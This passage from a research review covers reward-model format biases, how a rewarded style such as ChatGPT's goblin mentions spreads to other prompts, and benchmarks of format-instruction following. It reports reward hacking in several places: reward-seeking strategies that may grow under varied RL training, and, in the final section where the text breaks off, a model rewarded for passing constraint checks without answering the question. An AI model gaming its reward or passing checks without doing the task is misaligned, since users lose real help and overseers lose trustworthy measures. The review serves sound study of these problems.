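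A bonus for papers under every prompt would be part of the prompt-free reward, as would a bonus for correct grammar or good manners, which improve an answer to almost any question. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap between two answers as a sign of prejudice, of the kind that length bias produces, but it can also be a sign that one answer is better. If one answer about sleep is clear and the other is garbled, a good reward model should still score the clear one higher when both appear under a question about taxes.

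Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reached an apparently opposite conclusion by examining the scores of single responses. They took prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored each response under its own prompt, under four random prompts, and under three that a language model had written to ask for something else on a related subject. The table gives the average fall in score when the prompt was replaced, in standard deviations of the model's original scores.

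| Reward model | Fall under an unrelated prompt | Fall under a related task | Responses that score highest under their own prompt (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |

The last column compares each response's own prompt with the four random ones. Differences between prompt offsets can't explain these results, because when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the responses with one fixed reply, the original prompt scored highest only 19 to 21% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They also fitted a statistical model that divided the scores into contributions from the prompt, the response and the match between them. The match contributed the most, 4 to 18 times as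 much as the response.

Both findings can be true of the same reward model. Suppose a clear answer to a question about sleep scores 5 and a garbled one scores 3, and the same answers score 1 and −1 when the question is about taxes. Each answer loses 4 points because it no longer fits the prompt, but the gap between them is still 2. Mao and colleagues measured this gap, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that a loss common to both responses cancels out of it. The prompt may therefore have little effect on a reward model's preference between two responses that fit it equally well, but a large effect when only one of them fits.

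Prompt-template bias concerns a choice between a response that fits the request and one that doesn't. A strong penalty for a poor match would work against it, because the unrequested paper would score much lower than the brief before any offset. But this depends on whether the penalty applies to the wrong format. The related tasks come closest to testing this. They lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, but they changed what the user wanted in various ways, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test requests that differed only in format.

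The choice of loss also affects how strongly a reward model penalises a response that doesn't match the prompt. In one experiment, small reward models were trained on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons in two ways, with five random seeds each. One group used the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learned to predict each response's rating, which fixes the offset. At 1.7 billion parameters, an unrelated prompt lowered the score in both groups, by about 2.0 standard deviations with Bradley–Terry training and 2.8 with training on ratings.

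### Small departures from the request are harder to detect

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested a much smaller mismatch than an unrelated prompt. They had a language model write two longer versions of a good response, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question but remained fluent and polite. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of cases, no better than chance. A version trained with an extra signal about the prompt's intent preferred it in 64.2%.

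Lu and colleagues get the extra signal from a decoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. This is another way of separating what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. The better the reconstruction, the more of the prompt's intent the response is supposed to contain. The decoder gave the original response a better score than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but a better score than the response annotators had rejected in only 48.7%.

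Lu and colleagues conclude that their signal is independent of people's preferences and can add to them. The second figure also suggests why reward models are insensitive to small departures from the request. In ordinary preference data, both responses usually address the prompt, so how well they address it may do little to predict which one annotators chose. A reward model that learned to measure this would then gain little accuracy on its training data. The decoder may also be too crude to detect the differences that annotators cared about.

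Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that reward models could select solutions to mathematics problems almost as well without seeing the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write several solutions to each problem in four benchmarks, and a smaller Skywork reward model pick the best. They repeated the selection after deleting the question from the reward model's input. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions. A single solution without any selection averaged 64.4%.

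| Solutions per problem | Reward model sees the question | Reward model doesn't see the question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

Without access to the problem, the reward model achieved about four fifths of the improvement with 16 solutions and half with 4.

The reward model did use the question when there was one, since substituting the question from a different problem changed its scores more than deleting the question did. Changing the numbers in the question had an even larger effect, especially on GSM8K, the set of school problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models score a text on its consistency rather than on whether the solution is right. Their results also have a simpler explanation. A full solution usually repeats the numbers and the aim of the problem, so deleting the question removes little information.

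These reward models were trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, so the argument about undetermined offsets doesn't apply to them. Format requests also differ from mathematics problems, because an essay about healthy eating doesn't reveal that the user wanted an advertisement. A reward model has to get that information from the prompt.

### Prompt offsets carry information about quality

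Wang, Shi and colleagues assume that the average reward should be similar for every category of prompt once the bias is gone, so they take a high average to mean that the category has an inflated offset. But the average could also be high because the responses are good, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much of it reflects the quality of the responses.

The experiment used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset than HelpSteer2. Each prompt had four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each of the six reward models was used to select the 30% of responses it scored highest. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

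They then estimated each prompt's average score from 12 other responses, written by two small chatbots, and subtracted it. This did not change the ranking within each prompt, but it made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The responses that entered the selection had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while the ones they replaced averaged 3.15 to 3.31. Two closed judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points in the same test.

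Three of the six models were trained on pairwise comparisons, which do not constrain the offset, but their offsets were still informative. This is probably because a network that has learned to recognise good responses within each prompt applies the same knowledge across prompts, and so gives higher scores when all the responses to a prompt are good.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that these averages are useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses. Some models learned to match each prompt's true average rating, some learned averages shuffled between prompts, and some learned only the differences within each prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on true averages selected responses rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than those the other models selected. The models that learned only differences were slightly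 better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so a test of such rankings alone would have favoured them even though they were worse at selecting highly rated responses.

These results concern selecting data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that correcting rewards during RLHF has a different aim. Subtracting a constant from each prompt's rewards can't change which policy is best, whether or not the constant is informative. But the results do undermine category averages as evidence of bias, since tech articles could have the highest average in RM-Template partly because they were better responses.

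Quality doesn't fully explain why reward models score some prompts higher than others, however. In HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly varied from one prompt to another, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the differences came from the prompts or the responses by replacing every prompt with the same short instruction and scoring the responses again. After this change, 44 to 59% of the variation still lay between the groups of responses. If the offset depended only on the prompt, these differences should have disappeared. The reward models were therefore responding to something that responses to the same prompt have in common, as prompt-template bias requires.

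This change affected the original offsets more in some reward models than in others. For the Tulu 3 reward model, the average score for each prompt stayed much the same, with a concordance of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement. For Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the concordance was only 0.13, so mostly different groups scored highly under the shared instruction.

The shared feature may not be format, since responses to one prompt also share a topic. The artificial instruction may also have affected the scores. Length seems to play a small part, because adjusting for it changed the original shares by at most 5 percentage points. Whatever the feature is, it was at most weakly related to how helpful people found the responses. In HelpSteer, prompts' average scores correlated with their average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 when the models were given the real prompts, but at −0.03 to 0.15 when they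 were given only the shared instruction.

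## How does a rewarded style spread to prompts where it was never rewarded?

A chatbot can carry a style into answers where it doesn't belong, even when training rewards that style only under the right prompts, because training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, in which ChatGPT's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in answers on all sorts of subjects. Prompt-template bias is a different problem, in which the reward model itself gives a format extra points under prompts that don't call for it.

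### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

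Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them mostly in conversations where users had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy used a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, to make the model act as a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many "goblin" mentions as other responses.

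The system prompt explains part of this difference, since a playful mentor might mention goblins without any special training. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

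Because the outputs were not matched pairs, those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness around it. The policy would use the word more often in either case, because training increases the frequency of whatever the high-scoring outputs have in common.

OpenAI had applied this reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, which left the goblins in other conversations unexplained. The researchers tracked mentions of goblins during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

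OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. But another cause, such as a second reward that favoured creatures under every prompt, could have raised both rates. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

### Why a reward under one prompt changes answers to others

A policy with only two parameters is enough to produce this kind of spread. Let c be 1 when the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the probability that an answer mentions a goblin be

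p = σ(a + b·c).

The parameter a sets how common goblins are in general, and b sets how much the Nerdy prompt adds. Suppose a goblin earns a bonus r, and training uses only examples with the Nerdy prompt (c = 1). The average bonus is then r·p, where p is the probability of a goblin, and its slope is r·p(1 − p) with respect to both a and b. Each training step therefore raises both parameters by the same amount. The log-odds of a goblin, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by the sum of the two increases under the Nerdy prompt and by only the increase in a without it, which is half as much.

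The reward depends only on a + b, so raising b alone would have earned just as much. Gradient training splits the change between the two parameters because both affect the rewarded answers, and no example with c = 0 penalizes raising a.

In a real network, the split can be much less even. A system prompt adds a few sentences to an otherwise identical conversation, so most of the network's computation may be common to both conditions. If nine parameters like a act under both prompts and only one acts under the Nerdy prompt alone, the same calculation shows that the log-odds in the unrewarded condition move nine tenths as much as in the rewarded one. The table shows both cases for a policy that initially mentions goblins in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, after training has raised the Nerdy log-odds by 2.

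| | Nerdy answers with a goblin | Other answers with a goblin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.1% |
| After training, one shared parameter | 6.9% | 0.27% |
| After training, nine shared parameters | 6.9% | 0.60% |

With one shared parameter, goblins become about 7 times as common in Nerdy answers but only 2.7 times as common elsewhere. With nine shared parameters, they become about 7 times as common in Nerdy answers and 6 times as common elsewhere, which is closer to the nearly equal proportional increases that OpenAI observed. Goblins remain more than ten times as common under the Nerdy prompt despite these similar increases, so one personality can account for a large share of all mentions even when the habit has spread almost completely.

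Developers sometimes rely on this kind of spread deliberately. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the traits also improved in subject areas left out of training. The results were much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

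### A controlled test with animals and numbers

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made the kind of comparison missing from the goblin case, but on a much smaller scale. They had small Llama and Qwen chatbots write lists of numbers or invented syllables, and used a judge model to score the lists. The judge favoured a particular animal, in some runs because the researchers had written a love of elephants into its system prompt. The lists could not include the animals' names, and the chatbots never saw anything the judge wrote.

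For each run, Kim and Choi trained a second copy of the chatbot from the same starting point, using a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 training steps, they compared the probabilities the two chatbots assigned to each animal's name as an answer to questions about preferences. Any consistent difference had to come from the judges' scores. When they removed the part of the reward that differed between the judges, the effect disappeared.

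Their explanation extends the two-parameter example to a whole network. Let B be a tendency that the reward never measures directly, such as a preference for elephants. In one training step, B changes by approximately

ΔB ≈ η · Σ A(y) · k(y),

where the sum runs over the sampled responses and η is the step size. A(y) is how far response y scored above or below the others in its group, and k(y) is how much B rises when training makes y more probable. B therefore grows if the responses that score well also tend to be those with a high k. In the goblin example, B is the log-odds of a goblin without the Nerdy prompt, and k is positive for every Nerdy answer that mentions one, because making that answer more probable raises a.

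The effects were small. Kim and Choi detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings, where it typically changed the relative probability of the two animal names by a few per cent. The chatbots' sampled answers hardly changed. Judges built on the other model family had the same favourite animals but produced no detectable transfer, because their scores favoured different lists. The reward was also unusual, because it was the probability the judge model assigned to each list rather than a rating of the list's quality. The experiment shows that scores on one kind of text can shift behaviour on another, but spread between two prompts that both allow goblins is a much easier case.

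### How reused outputs pass the habit on

Developers often train a new model partly on text that earlier models wrote, which gives a habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the high-scoring outputs mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, OpenAI uses some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them.

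If 1% of the fine-tuning examples mention goblins, the model should learn to mention goblins about 1% of the time. Copying alone would keep the habit at that rate. The habit grows only if there is selection, either by a reward in the next round of reinforcement learning or by developers who keep only the highest-scoring outputs as examples. The gains then compound from one generation to the next, as in iterative DPO.

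If developers reuse an example from a Nerdy conversation without its system prompt, fine-tuning directly teaches the model to mention goblins in ordinary answers. Even with the prompt included, each such example raises both a and b.

The loop helps explain why GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less frequent in GPT-5.4's answers. Retiring a personality removes its system prompt but doesn't change the model's parameters. In the two-parameter model, retiring the personality sets c to 0 for every user, so b no longer has any effect, but a stays at its raised level.

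GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without its Nerdy personality, even though GPT-5.5 never had that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and many of the model's fine-tuning examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin". A search of the examples also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI does not say how much of the habit came from these examples and how much from GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning.

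For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the creature references.

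### What would keep a style in its place

Removing the reward also removes the encouragement the Nerdy personality was supposed to get. To keep a style under one prompt and out of the others, training needs examples of both kinds of prompt. In the two-parameter model, a bonus for goblins at c = 1 pushes a and b up, while an equal deduction at c = 0 pushes only a down. If the two pushes on a are equally strong, a stays where it is and only b increases.

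The deduction is weak at first for a rare habit. Its strength depends on p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when goblins appear in 0.1% of ordinary answers, compared with 0.01 for the Nerdy answers. When a model almost never mentions goblins in ordinary answers, there is almost nothing for training to penalise, so the habit has to spread a little before the deduction can limit it. Developers can avoid this delay by writing or selecting examples, such as pairs in which the plain answer is preferred under an ordinary prompt and the playful one is preferred under the Nerdy prompt.

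Ordinary prompts on which goblins don't affect the reward don't help by themselves, because they don't push a in either direction. Adding a KL penalty on those prompts does help, because it penalizes any change in the policy there. With this penalty, the best solution returns a to its starting value and leaves b to produce all the goblins the reward favors. This agrees with the exponential tilt, under which a policy should not change on prompts where every response earns the same reward. But the penalty is weak while the habit is rare, so a short training run may end before the penalty has had much effect.

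Developers could also control which parameters each training example changes. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) sent the updates from outputs flagged as reward hacking to a separate set of parameters, then removed those parameters after training. This worked in small models.

### Varied training favours habits that work everywhere

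The goblin reward applied under one system prompt, but a habit can also earn reward in many kinds of task at once. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments.

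The two-parameter model gives a simplified explanation. Suppose there are N kinds of task, the reward favours a habit in all of them, and the log-odds of the habit in task i are a + bᵢ. If training divides a fixed number of equal steps among the tasks, every step raises a, but only one step in N raises any particular bᵢ. On a new kind of task, where only a has changed, the log-odds rise N/(N + 1) times as much as on the trained ones. That is half as much after training on one kind of task and 90% as much after training on nine. A trick rewarded in only one of the nine gets a ninth of the steps.

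Van der Weij and co-authors are most concerned with reward-seeking, a strategy in which a model works out what will score well and does that. *Physics of RL*, an essay on a toy model of the same question, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. Neither work is about formatting, but lists and bold text fit the description of a strategy that works across environments, since a policy can add them to almost any answer. The argument applies only where the reward favours them in most kinds of task. If lists raise the score of instructions and lower the score of letters, varied training teaches the policy to use lists in instructions but not in letters.

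### Does the same happen with layout?

OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin" did not cover lists, headings or bold text, but the general parts of its explanation apply to them too, because they don't depend on the feature being a word. A reward can favour a surface feature that its designers never meant to encourage, shared parameters can spread that feature to other prompts, and reused outputs can pass it to later models.

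Lists are much more common than goblins before training. If 30% of answers contain a list under every prompt, and training under one prompt raises the log-odds there by 2, lists appear in 76% of answers under that prompt. With one shared parameter, they also rise from 30% to 54% of answers under every other prompt. The same shift raised goblins from 0.1% to 0.27%. A spreading preference for lists would therefore change far more answers, but it would be harder to recognise, because a list often suits the question and a goblin almost never does.

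The spread of a format preference would also be harder to trace. OpenAI could separate spread from direct reward because the Nerdy reward applied under only one system prompt. A general reward model scores answers to every prompt, so when a chatbot starts using lists everywhere, the reward model may have scored lists higher everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two either, because their biased reward models scored the answers to all the training prompts. Direct reward alone could explain the increase in bold text and lists.

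*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models' internal features during training. The changes were small and gradual, and were mostly in formatting features in the late layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. If a model uses the same formatting features for many kinds of prompt, changing them could easily affect answers outside the training tasks. To test that, researchers would have to reward a layout under only one prompt and count how often it appears under others.

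## How well do models drop a default format when asked, and does the reward teach them to?

A chatbot that writes bullet points by default does little harm if it stops when a user asks for plain prose. Most tests of instruction following can't show whether a model drops its default, because they count how many responses satisfy an instruction. A model that would have written prose anyway passes a ban on bullets.

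IFEval, the best-known of these tests, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models now score almost perfectly on it. However, the models' usual answers may have met many of these requirements even without the instruction.

### Comparing a model with its own default

In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded the default formats of ten models by having them answer 910 questions that contained no formatting instructions. Language models then checked each answer for 66 features, such as bullet lists, bold text and closing offers of further help. The average answer had about ten of these features.

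The benchmark has 5,000 instructions, each adding three format constraints to one of the questions. Each constraint either requires or bans a feature. It goes against a model's default if it bans a feature that the model's own answer contained or requires one that the answer lacked. For Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, 7,041 of the 15,000 constraints (47%) already matched its default.

The correction rate covers only constraints that go against the default. Suppose a model's usual answer to the sleep question has a bulleted list and ends by offering to draw up a bedtime plan, but has no headings. Three different instructions then test it:

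| Instruction | No bullets | Use headings | No closing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| 2 | Obeyed | Ignored | Not asked |
| 3 | Obeyed | Not asked | Not asked |

The empty places hold constraints that match the default, and the model meets all of them. A feature counts as corrected only if the model obeys every instruction that mentions it. The model corrects the bullets but not the headings, and the closing offer isn't scored on its own because only one instruction mentions it, so the score for single features is 1 out of 2.

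To pass on a pair of features, the model must obey every instruction that mentions either one. Only the pair of bullets and closing offer passes, so the score is 1 out of 3 for pairs and 0 for all three features together. The correction rate is the average of the three scores, or 28%. Ordinary compliance would be 67%, because the model fully obeyed two of the three instructions.

### How often ten models changed their format

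The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Instructions fully obeyed | Correction rate | Single features corrected | Three features corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 62.3 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.8 | 60.3 | 76.8 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8 | 55.5 | 74.3 | 37.1 |
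| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4 | 44.8 | 65.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5 | 47.8 | 67.0 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 42.3 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 56.3 | 34.0 | 54.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8 | 40.1 | 62.0 | 20.6 |

The two measures rank some models differently. Qwen3.5-9B fully followed the fewest instructions but corrected its defaults more often than the much larger Qwen3-235B.

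The correction rate is strict, because a single feature appeared in about four instructions on average and a model got no credit for the feature if it failed any of them. The benchmark's figures on violations imply that Kimi K3 obeyed about 93% of the individual requests to change such a feature, and Qwen3.5-9B about 78%. The instructions were also harder than ordinary ones, because Gao and colleagues ranked the candidates by how often the ten models obeyed them and discarded the easiest. The rates therefore don't measure how often a chatbot will ignore an everyday request for prose.

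Qwen3.6-27B met 84.1% of the constraints that went against its default format and 87.3% of those that didn't, which is a more direct sign of the default's influence. If it had failed the first kind as rarely as the second, it would have had about 12% fewer failures overall, so most of its failures have other causes. For example, a model that already uses headings can still fail an instruction to use exactly two headings with particular names.

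The true influence of the default could be larger or smaller than this. The researchers took only one unprompted answer to each question, so if a model uses bullets half the time, whether a ban on bullets counts as going against its default depends on chance. This obscures some of the difference between the two groups. But some constraints may go against the default because they are difficult, such as a request to draw a diagram in text characters, and a model could fail those even if its default had no influence.

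The published results also combine instructions that ban a feature with instructions that require one, so it is unclear whether it is harder for models to leave out a habitual feature or to add an unfamiliar one. Bans are the better test of a habit that training has rewarded.

Models that formatted heavily by default were not clearly worse at dropping that formatting when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 used the fewest formatting features, about 8 per answer, and had a correction rate of 42.3%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used the most, about 13, and had a correction rate of 60.3%. With only ten models of very different sizes, these results can't establish a trend.

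Some failures also disappear with a better prompt. The researchers added the same text to every instruction for Qwen3.5-9B, telling it to identify all the constraints, plan the simplest structure that meets them, leave out anything not requested, and check its answer before finishing. The share of instructions it fully obeyed rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, and its correction rate rose from 40.3% to 46.1%. The model could therefore follow many of the requests it had ignored.

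### Several requests at once

Users often have several formatting requirements and may add one halfway through a conversation. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, with one to three constraints that a program could check in the final response. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

On average, the models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of all tasks. These rates are much lower than in *ReFormBench* because the constraints require unusual precision, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. In a separate set of tasks with requirements closer to ordinary user requests, such as keeping a persona, the models met 90.6% of the individual requirements.

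The models met between 33% and 40% of individual constraints even as constraints were added, so the pass rate fell because each extra constraint was another chance to fail. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the share of constraints that Qwen3.6-27B met was also 3 to 4 percentage points lower when it handled three in one response than when it handled each separately.

Xu and colleagues found that models broke early requests about as often as recent ones, and that conversation length had no effect. If models tended to slip back into their usual format during a conversation, they should have broken early requests more often. However, the tested models wrote only the final response in conversations that other models had generated. Seeing earlier answers that follow the requested format may make it easier for a model to keep following it than if it had to maintain the format itself. Xu and colleagues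 also cite a study of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy fell.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made responses several times as long, counting the reasoning. Turning reasoning on doesn't change a model's parameters or the reward that trained it, so at least some of the failures came from a lack of planning at the time of writing.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on writing whole documents. In some tasks each constraint applied to one section of an outline, and in others every constraint applied to the whole response, as a ban on bullets normally does. The scores below are the average share of requirements that each model met, weighted slightly differently in the two kinds of task.

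| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower scores in the second column. Even on tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared did significantly worse when the constraints covered the whole response.

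### Can the reward detect a violation?

Reinforcement learning can teach a chatbot to obey a format request only if obeying earns more reward. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for a list and subtracts 0.3 if the prompt bans lists. A banned list would still score 0.2 higher than equally good prose. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a list by about 7 on prompts that ban them.

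Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether reward models give lower scores to responses that break instructions. They added a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", to each of 160 prompts written by real users. For each prompt, they collected one response that satisfied the constraint and three that didn't, and checked them with a program. A reward model passes if it scores the compliant response highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

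The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded on 66.3% of the prompts. This is the model in which an automated search found a preference for extra spaces. Most of the other leading systems scored between 35% and 55%, including Claude Opus 4, which scored 41.9% as a judge model. On a different set of prompts, where the Skywork model had to pick out the one response that stayed on topic, it scored 98.4%. A reward model can therefore recognise relevant answers very well and still miss many violations of an explicit instruction.

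*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model ranks several responses, as a reward model does during training. The benchmark has 842 instructions with about five constraints each, some of them from earlier turns or system prompts. For each instruction, one language model wrote eight responses, and the ground truth comes from human annotators or, for some instructions, a checking program. One response counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other does and at least one more.

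The researchers compared each system's ranking with this order using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The best judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609 with a checklist of the constraints, while people reached 0.755. Dedicated reward models give only an overall score, so they can't use a checklist. The best of them was again the Skywork model, at 0.133, meaning it ordered only about 57% of the pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513 without a checklist, so the lack of a checklist does not explain the reward models' poor results.

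The average may understate accuracy on format constraints. Wen and colleagues found that judge models generally assessed format and numerical constraints more accurately than constraints on style or on the situation a response should suit. They did not break down the reward models' results by type of constraint.

Both benchmarks also leave out the hardest case for a biased reward model, in which the response that breaks the instruction uses a format the model tends to score highly. Wen and colleagues removed pairs whose responses differed greatly in style or format, or in which the less compliant response was better written. Malik and colleagues checked that meeting the constraint had not otherwise harmed the response. These choices isolate the ability to detect violations, but they make the task easier than judging an otherwise appealing bulleted list written for a user who asked for no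 bullets.

One remedy is to include responses that violate instructions in the training pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a small language model. The developers had people construct and annotate pairs for instruction constraints, then trained the model with DPO. The report cites length control as a typical success.

### Adding program checks to the reward

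Many format requests don't need a trained judge, since a program can count bullets or sentences without error. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined such checks with two scores from a language model. Before training, they prepared a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt, together with small programs for any requirement that a program can verify. The reward for a response is

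R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α),

where s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of checks that the response passes, and s_g is an overall quality score. All three lie between 0 and 1. When a prompt has nothing to check, the formula drops s_c and divides by 1 + α.

Suppose a user asks for sleep advice in one sentence without bullets. This request gives two checks, whether the response is one sentence and whether it avoids bullets. The table uses invented scores and sets α to 1.

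| Response | Rubric | Overall quality | Checks passed | Reward without checks | Reward with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Bulleted plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 of 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The checks reverse the order here, but a response can fail a check and still rank higher. A response that fails one of four checks loses only 0.08, which an overall quality score 2.5 points higher on the original ten-point scale would offset. A judge model's strong preference for lists could therefore outweigh one broken rule among several.

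To find out what each part contributes, Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different rewards, keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training fixed. One reward came from the Skywork reward model alone. IFBench is newer than IFEval and tests 58 other types of constraint, and WritingBench measures writing quality.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
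|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric and overall quality | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall quality and checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The ordinary reward model improved writing about as much as the combined reward did. On instruction following, it slightly lowered the IFEval score but raised the IFBench score. Most of the combined reward's advantage on IFEval came from the rubric and the overall score, and the checks added another 3.5 points. These results are the most direct evidence on whether a reward teaches compliance, but they come from one chatbot and one reward model, and neither test compares the chatbot with its own default format.

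*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared two training methods using the same prompts and checks. Reinforcement learning with the checks as the reward consistently gave better results than DPO training on pairs of responses in which one passed every check and the other failed at least one.

Automated checks can find bullet markers, but they can't easily tell a short brief from an academic paper, so they would do little against prompt-template bias.

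### Passing the checks without doing the task

Rewarding a model only for passing automated checks creates a new opportunity for reward hacking. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with program-checked constraints. A response earned 1 if it met every constraint and almost nothing otherwise, whether or not it answered the question.

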